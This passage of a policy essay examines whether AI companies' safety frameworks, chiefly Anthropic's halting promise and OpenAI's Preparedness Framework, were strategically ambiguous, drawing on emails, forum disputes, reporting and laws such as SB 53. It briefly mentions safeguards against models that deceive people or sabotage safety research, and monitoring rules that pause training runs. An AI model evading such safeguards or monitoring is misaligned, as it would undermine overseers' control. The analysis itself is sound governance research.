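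He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) published the email to show that he had understood the plan, and reported his reply, "Yup". The main text of OpenAI's post replaces the remark about recruitment with an ellipsis, but the archive Internal Tech Emails reproduces the whole sentence.

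This is close to documentary proof of strategic ambiguity. A leader knew that "open" could refer to the science or to the benefits, expected the company to move from one to the other, and saw that openness would attract researchers in the meantime. OpenAI could change course without changing its name, which is the freedom to reinterpret that Eisenberg described.

Even so, the email is incomplete proof. Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason to share research, not as a reason to keep using an ambiguous word. If OpenAI did share its research at first, the recruits got what they expected for a while, but weren't warned that the sharing would stop. The email is also about the company's mission and predates its first safety framework by almost eight years. It shows that a founder of a leading AI company could think this way, but not that the people who later drafted its safety rules did.

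### Changing the meaning between revisions

Eisenberg's theory predicts that leaders will reinterpret a text rather than change its wording. Anthropic's history mostly contradicts this. It openly removed its promise to halt, and it has also settled smaller questions by changing the text. In July 2026, it added a note that its threshold for automated research would not be met if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Four months later, it announced that it had met the threshold.

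Anthropic has sometimes relied on a convenient reading of its policy. Reviewing its first year under the policy, it disclosed in 2024 that it had replaced some tests of its models' autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It had also finished a round of tests three days late, and described the rule on timing as ambiguous. Both issues were minor, and Anthropic rewrote both rules. It also said it intended to clarify ambiguities proactively, but it didn't do so on the much more important question of when it would halt.

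OpenAI provides better evidence for the theory. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI hadn't used the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The company called its own wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had explained in the model's safety report that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model did not.

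OpenAI therefore left the framework itself unchanged and used a separate document, published with the product, to change or clarify what the framework required. Accounts differ on whether this was a change or a clarification. Scientific uncertainty explains only part of this. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but it didn't need one to know whether its drafters had meant to set one condition or two.

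Legal caution is a stronger rival explanation here, because a company facing fines has good reason to describe a disputed rule as ambiguous. But a cautious lawyer would normally have amended the rule before the launch, as California's law allows. Perhaps nobody noticed the problem in time, or the company didn't want to be seen removing a safeguard just as it released a riskier model. OpenAI stated its reading publicly at the launch, and that reading may be what the drafters had always meant.

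In August, OpenAI had to interpret its rule on halting after it warned that Astra might be a Critical model. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and other research continued during the pause, and that OpenAI called this "pacing model development". Many projects involving Astra or cyber research stayed on hold after the two-week pause in training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

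OpenAI treated a rule about halting as if it required only a partial pause, though it had not yet changed the rule. Constantin reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023. Its drafters could not have known then what a model like Astra would require, but that doesn't explain why the company interpreted the rule so narrowly.

OpenAI can write an exact stopping rule when it wants to. Its new monitoring procedures require staff to pause a training run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. But pausing a single run is a much smaller decision than stopping development, and far fewer people outside the company would object to it.

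Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't expect a policy like this to make any frontier company slow down by a significant amount on its own. OpenAI's two-week partial pause may contradict that prediction, depending on what counts as "significant".

### How far to trust the drafters

People usually find an admission more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, as Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic was responsible for a false impression did. But admitting to poor communication is less damaging than admitting to a plan to mislead, so a drafter who had used ambiguity strategically might have written the same sentence.

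His account is also subject to the usual errors of memory and hindsight. He helped invent these policies, but he wasn't a full-time employee when Anthropic published the 2023 and 2024 versions, and other people approved them. The explanations for version 3.0 also differ in emphasis. Anthropic's announcement gives slow government action as a main reason, whereas Karnofsky writes that this was old news and that he mostly wanted to fix design flaws. Both explanations can be sincere, because people can support the same text for different reasons.

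The people who drafted OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have said little publicly about drafting them. OpenAI's executives have explained how they responded to Astra, but not why somebody wrote "halt further development" without defining it. The Sutskever email isn't distorted by hindsight, but OpenAI chose to publish it during a lawsuit in which it was useful.

Internal messages from the autumn of 2024 would be more useful than any of this evidence. They might show why Anthropic widened its exception, kept the promise in the summary and left the wider exception off its list of notable changes. The reason could be a careful plan to satisfy two audiences, or a drafter may simply have thought that exceptions belong in footnotes.

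## How employees, critics and regulators read the frameworks

A text is ambiguous only if people interpret it differently, so evidence from readers matters as much as evidence from drafters. Most of the evidence from readers concerns Anthropic and comes from people who follow AI safety closely and argue about it on the online forum LessWrong. They aren't representative of the public or even of the company's staff. People who feel betrayed are more likely to write long comments than people who didn't much care, and people who never trusted the company like to say so. But the commenters quote each other's old posts and correct each other's mistakes, so we can sometimes check what someone understood at the time.

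### What Anthropic said about the frontier

The first dispute began before Anthropic had a safety policy. Many people who worried about AI believed the company had promised not to "push the frontier", meaning that it wouldn't make the most capable AI even more capable. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had invested in Anthropic, got that impression from talking to Amodei. Another person discussed the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier to study their safety. Both accounts could be right if "pushing the frontier" meant releasing such a model, not merely building one.

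Anthropic's written position was narrower. It said in March 2023 that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. Some readers could take this as a rule about research papers, and others as a sign of a broader attitude that would also apply to products.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, readers argued about whether the company had broken its word. According to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, many employees denied that Anthropic had advanced the state of the art. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remembers people saying that Anthropic had never promised not to. The employees who spoke to Habryka were disputing the facts, whereas the defence Mowshowitz remembers is deniability in the strict sense. That defence was easy to give because the assurances were mostly spoken and nobody could point to a text.

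Mowshowitz accepts that the promise may have grown stronger as people repeated it to each other. He objects that Anthropic must have known what they believed, that some of them were choosing jobs or deciding whether to support the company on that basis, and that he saw no attempt to correct them. During the dispute, another reader had considered whether staff noticed the misunderstanding and left it alone because it helped the company, or heard it once or twice and thought little of it. Only the first would be strategic ambiguity, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

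Moskovitz read the wording as a promise, the stricter meaning, which is surprising because an investor might be expected to read it more loosely than a safety researcher would. He is an unusual investor, since he also gives money to reduce the risks of AI, but his case shows that it is risky to guess an audience's reading from its financial interests.

Anthropic's safety policy, published in September 2023, made the earlier assurance harder to interpret. One reader who believed that Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier found nothing in the policy to contradict this. The reader noticed only later that the wording would also let Anthropic push the frontier whenever it judged this safe. Eisenberg expected people to interpret abstract words to fit what they already believed, as this reader describes doing.

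### "An explicit commitment"

Habryka kept asking employees about the frontier. He reports that in almost every conversation they told him that statements about capabilities may have been vague, but the safety policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold Anthropic to it. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. At most, they conceded that Anthropic would revise it after learning what a good policy looked like. He doesn't remember anyone saying that it depended on other companies adopting something similar.

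This is one man's memory of private conversations, and the setting probably influenced what he heard. The employees were defending Anthropic against the charge of breaking a promise, and pointing to a firmer promise is a natural defense. They might have described the policy more cautiously to a new colleague. Habryka makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments he found clear and consistent over the years. A critic who only wanted to damage Anthropic would have had little reason to add that.

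Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and couldn't recall coming across such promises. He had mostly seen people quote Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had told a critic that the policy made it very clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on that question, and by April 2026 its odds were close to zero.

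After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the text drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. A critic replied that the text left out the most important condition, which was that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea.

The underlying disagreement was about whether a "commitment" includes a promise not to change the policy. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, suggested the wording "committed to" something "under this policy". Mowshowitz thought the honest word was "intending". Choosing between these phrases doesn't require scientific knowledge, so honest uncertainty about the science can't explain why Anthropic used the strongest word for more than two years.

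Karnofsky's writing caused a similar argument. A commenter quoted a report in which Karnofsky described commitments to delay a model if the safeguards weren't ready. The commenter said it would be odd if this silently meant "unless others don't delay". But later in the same report, Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses for that situation. Both quotations were accurate, so a reader's impression depended on how far they had read.

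The table sets out how several people understood Anthropic's promise to halt before the company gave it up in February 2026.

| Reader | What they took the promise to mean | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who spoke to Habryka | A commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to | His memory of the conversations |
| Hubinger | Clear conditions for a pause, in a text that could change | His earlier comments and his later explanation of them |
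| Karnofsky | A rule with an escape clause, intended to lead to regulation | His published writing |
| A critic writing before the revision | No strict requirement to pause, despite the way Anthropic presented it | A post from before the revision |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI | An empty promise | His own statement afterwards |

### Was it a broken promise?

The *Wall Street Journal* reported version 3.0 under a headline saying that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments. Mowshowitz agreed in an essay published on 1 April 2026, arguing that the company had broken important promises that people had relied on. He thought this would make it harder to trust Anthropic, and harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He also thanked the company for being open about the change before it had to choose, because he thought quietly changing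 the policy just before a launch would have been worse.

He stressed that almost none of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep its promise if that led to a pointless pause. One commenter thought the old policy was so unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it, but still wanted the company to face consequences for abandoning it. The critics' point was that someone can be right to break a promise and still owe an apology, as when a person who promised to help a friend move house has to take a child to hospital instead.

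It is harder to establish whether people relied on the promise. A commenter with the username aysja wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Aysja argued that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the if-then rules that were the point of the policy. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that he had worked on other projects that changed almost beyond recognition and would have predicted the same for this one. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaints about reliance, but wanted details. Most of the complaints describe what other people relied on. A few first-hand accounts from employees who took a job because of the policy would be much better evidence.

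Critics' accounts of what they said earlier also need checking. Yudkowsky said he had never put any faith in the policy and asked readers to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter searched for an earlier statement in which he called it that and found none. Habryka then recalled Yudkowsky making such predictions to Anthropic staff in 2024, in front of about thirty people. Another commenter claimed that people had warned Anthropic its thresholds were too ambiguous. When asked for examples, the commenter couldn't remember any public ones and admitted to having mostly thought it privately.

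Before the revision, though, at least one critic, the one in the table, warned in a public post that Anthropic's presentation was misleading in practice, because the policy didn't strictly require a pause and the company probably wouldn't make one. Anthropic could therefore have learned of both readings while the old promise was still in force. The people in charge of the text may not have seen the post, but its existence makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

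### How long readers stayed together

Mowshowitz describes safety policies as a compromise between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to keep building it. The first group could accept further development because the companies would stop if their safeguards weren't good enough, and the second could accept the policies because nothing had to stop yet. If he is right, the compromise was an example of unified diversity across much of a professional field.

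People also acted together on the idea behind the frameworks. One critic guessed that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into plans that relied on such policies, including the work of organizations that test models for dangerous capabilities. Others thought this was too high. A METR employee objected that only two or three of its staff had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining, so METR hadn't drawn many people away from other safety work. The exact share is unknown, but nobody in the argument denied that many people had put effort into the idea.

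Ambiguity does not fully explain this agreement. Hubinger supported the policies because he hoped governments would turn them into law, and after the revision he said people should expect less from them because that had become very unlikely. Someone could share his hope while knowing that a company might change its own rules. Sceptics such as Yudkowsky had never joined the agreement.

Eisenberg's theory suggests that such an agreement should collapse when somebody has to act on it. Much of the agreement over Anthropic's policy collapsed earlier. The dispute began because the company replaced the text with a clearer one, before any model had forced it to choose between halting and breaking its commitment. Drafters who were being strategically ambiguous would have had good reason to wait, since that choice might never have come. Karnofsky expected readers to ask why Anthropic hadn't waited,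 and answered that he wished it had made the change much sooner.

Compromise among drafters explains some of the evidence better than strategic ambiguity does. Habryka heard one account from Karnofsky and another from nearly everybody else, whereas a company coordinating its ambiguity would probably have had its staff give the same account. But Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited enormously from the firmer account, whoever was responsible, and that it would be unreasonable for outsiders to treat this as an accident.

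Since then Mowshowitz has read Anthropic's promises in the least generous way. Version 3.0 doesn't make clear how hard the company will try to meet its own recommendations for the industry if others ignore them. A trusting reader might assume it will try very hard. Mowshowitz says that nothing in the document is a commitment, and that Anthropic should stop using the word. This fits Eisenberg's claim that ambiguity amplifies what people already think of the source, although his earlier disappointment could also explain his caution.

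### Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

The argument reached Anthropic's chief executive in October 2026, after *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The journalist Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft made the company's pitch ring hollow. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, complained that Anthropic's response to such criticism still avoided the main issue. He listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company it was.

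*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list. Most of the items concern computing power, lobbying or public statements, but two concern safety policies. Calvin objected that version 3.0 abandoned the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. He also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

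Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei replied on 21 October with a list of his own. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. For example, the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by waiting. He conceded that the company could have handled some things better, including the draft bill. According to Mowshowitz, he defended version 3.0 and the compliance framework by arguing that the company needed flexibility.

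Anthropic's chief executive didn't dispute Calvin's reading of version 3.0. Both men understood that the company had given up a unilateral promise, but they disagreed about whether that was wise. Their shared reading is some evidence that the new policy is less ambiguous than the old one on this point.

Amodei's description of the company's strategy leaves more room for interpretation. He wrote that many of Calvin's complaints followed from a theory Anthropic had held for years, the "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Someone who had heard in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier might not recognize this as the same theory. The slogan could describe a company that leads on safety while staying slightly behind on capabilities, or one that leads on both. Eisenberg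 thought ambiguity helped organizations change while keeping a sense of continuity, and the slogan could have that effect even if nobody intended it. Amodei did describe the importance of being at the frontier as a lesson he had learned repeatedly, which suggests that his view developed over time.

Readers like Calvin and Mowshowitz make ambiguity riskier for companies. They save old versions, compare clauses and remember what employees said, so a company can't easily rely on people forgetting. Amodei's answer had more than 800,000 views by the time Constantin reported on it, which suggests that a specialist's complaint can reach a large audience. But much of the damage to a company comes late. By the time Mowshowitz's April essay quoted the wider exception that Anthropic had added to its promise in October 2024, the company had already had about eighteen months of whatever benefit came from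 the promise seeming firmer than it was.

Close reading may also discourage companies from making promises. Mowshowitz noticed that people tended to read the old policy as a set of hard commitments, and that Karnofsky treated this as a further reason to drop them. This exasperated Mowshowitz, because fear of angry readers had given the commitments their value. A company that expects such readers could write more clearly, but it could also make fewer promises that it might later regret.

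In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was importantly costly. Anthropic's pause on general releases, which Eadicicco reported on 30 November, is too recent to count as extended. If it lasts, Mowshowitz and Anthropic's defenders may disagree about what "extended" and "importantly costly" mean.

### What the law does to the wording

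California's SB 53 gives these disputes legal consequences. It requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover subjects such as thresholds, safeguards and the internal use of models. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

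The law mostly doesn't say how strict the framework must be, so the penalty depends on what the company chose to promise. Suppose one developer writes that it will finish its cyber tests at least 30 days before every launch, and another that it will test "as appropriate". If both finish the tests 27 days before a launch, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Its lawyers will probably suggest softer wording next time. The example is realistic, since Anthropic once missed a testing deadline in its own policy by three days, at a time when this had no legal consequences.

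Vague wording also has legal risks. If the second developer skips a test, it may have to persuade a court that no test was appropriate. The first developer can prove compliance with a dated report. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer exact wording for things the company is certain it can do, and loose wording or silence for everything else. Frameworks would then become more precise about paperwork and less precise about stopping.

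SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. This makes revisions public but does little to protect a reader who relied on the old text.

A company can also reduce its legal risk by keeping its binding promises in a different document from its ambitious ones. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate framework for legal requirements, and it explains why Calvin cared about what Anthropic had left out of its version. In a separate legal document, a company can be quite clear about how little it is promising, but employees and journalists may go on reading the ambitious document and assume that the law enforces it.

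Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice have to be more precise. They define measurable tiers of risk, explain why they consider a given level acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. One commenter asked Karnofsky why he thought no government had come close to requiring companies to pause, when this rule seemed to require it. The rule does require a company to stop at some point, but the company writes the criteria for "acceptable". Weak criteria could therefore satisfy the wording, and much depends on how hard officials are willing to push back.

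The Code also gives the EU's AI Office access to a company's unredacted framework, while the public may see only a summary. The company can then give the regulator exact details without publishing them.

Anthropic dropped its promise to halt in version 3.0, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the idea did not come from the law. Karnofsky had started pushing for the change in February 2025, months before California passed the law. The law may still have made the change more urgent or more attractive to the company's lawyers. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic was the first company to change its policy so that following the policy no longer bound it to such promises.

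The leaked bill gave lawmakers a closer look at Anthropic's drafting. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, but critics thought it set the burden of proof so high that the government could hardly ever use this power. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but that the bar couldn't be so high that nobody used the power when it was needed. Each side could agree with half of that sentence, which leaves open where the bar should be.

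He was more definite about another disputed part of the bill, which would have overridden some state laws. He said Anthropic would rewrite the language to match its intentions and make clearer that states could still regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. A company that wanted to preserve both readings would have defended the existing text. But the existing draft had no chance of pleasing the critics, so Anthropic gave up little by offering to rewrite it.

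Under SB 53, a court could reject a company's reading of its own framework. For example, it could decide whether OpenAI's rule on safeguards had one condition or two, the question raised by the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that disagrees with a company's reading can't take the company to court under SB 53. It can publish its objection and ask the state to act.
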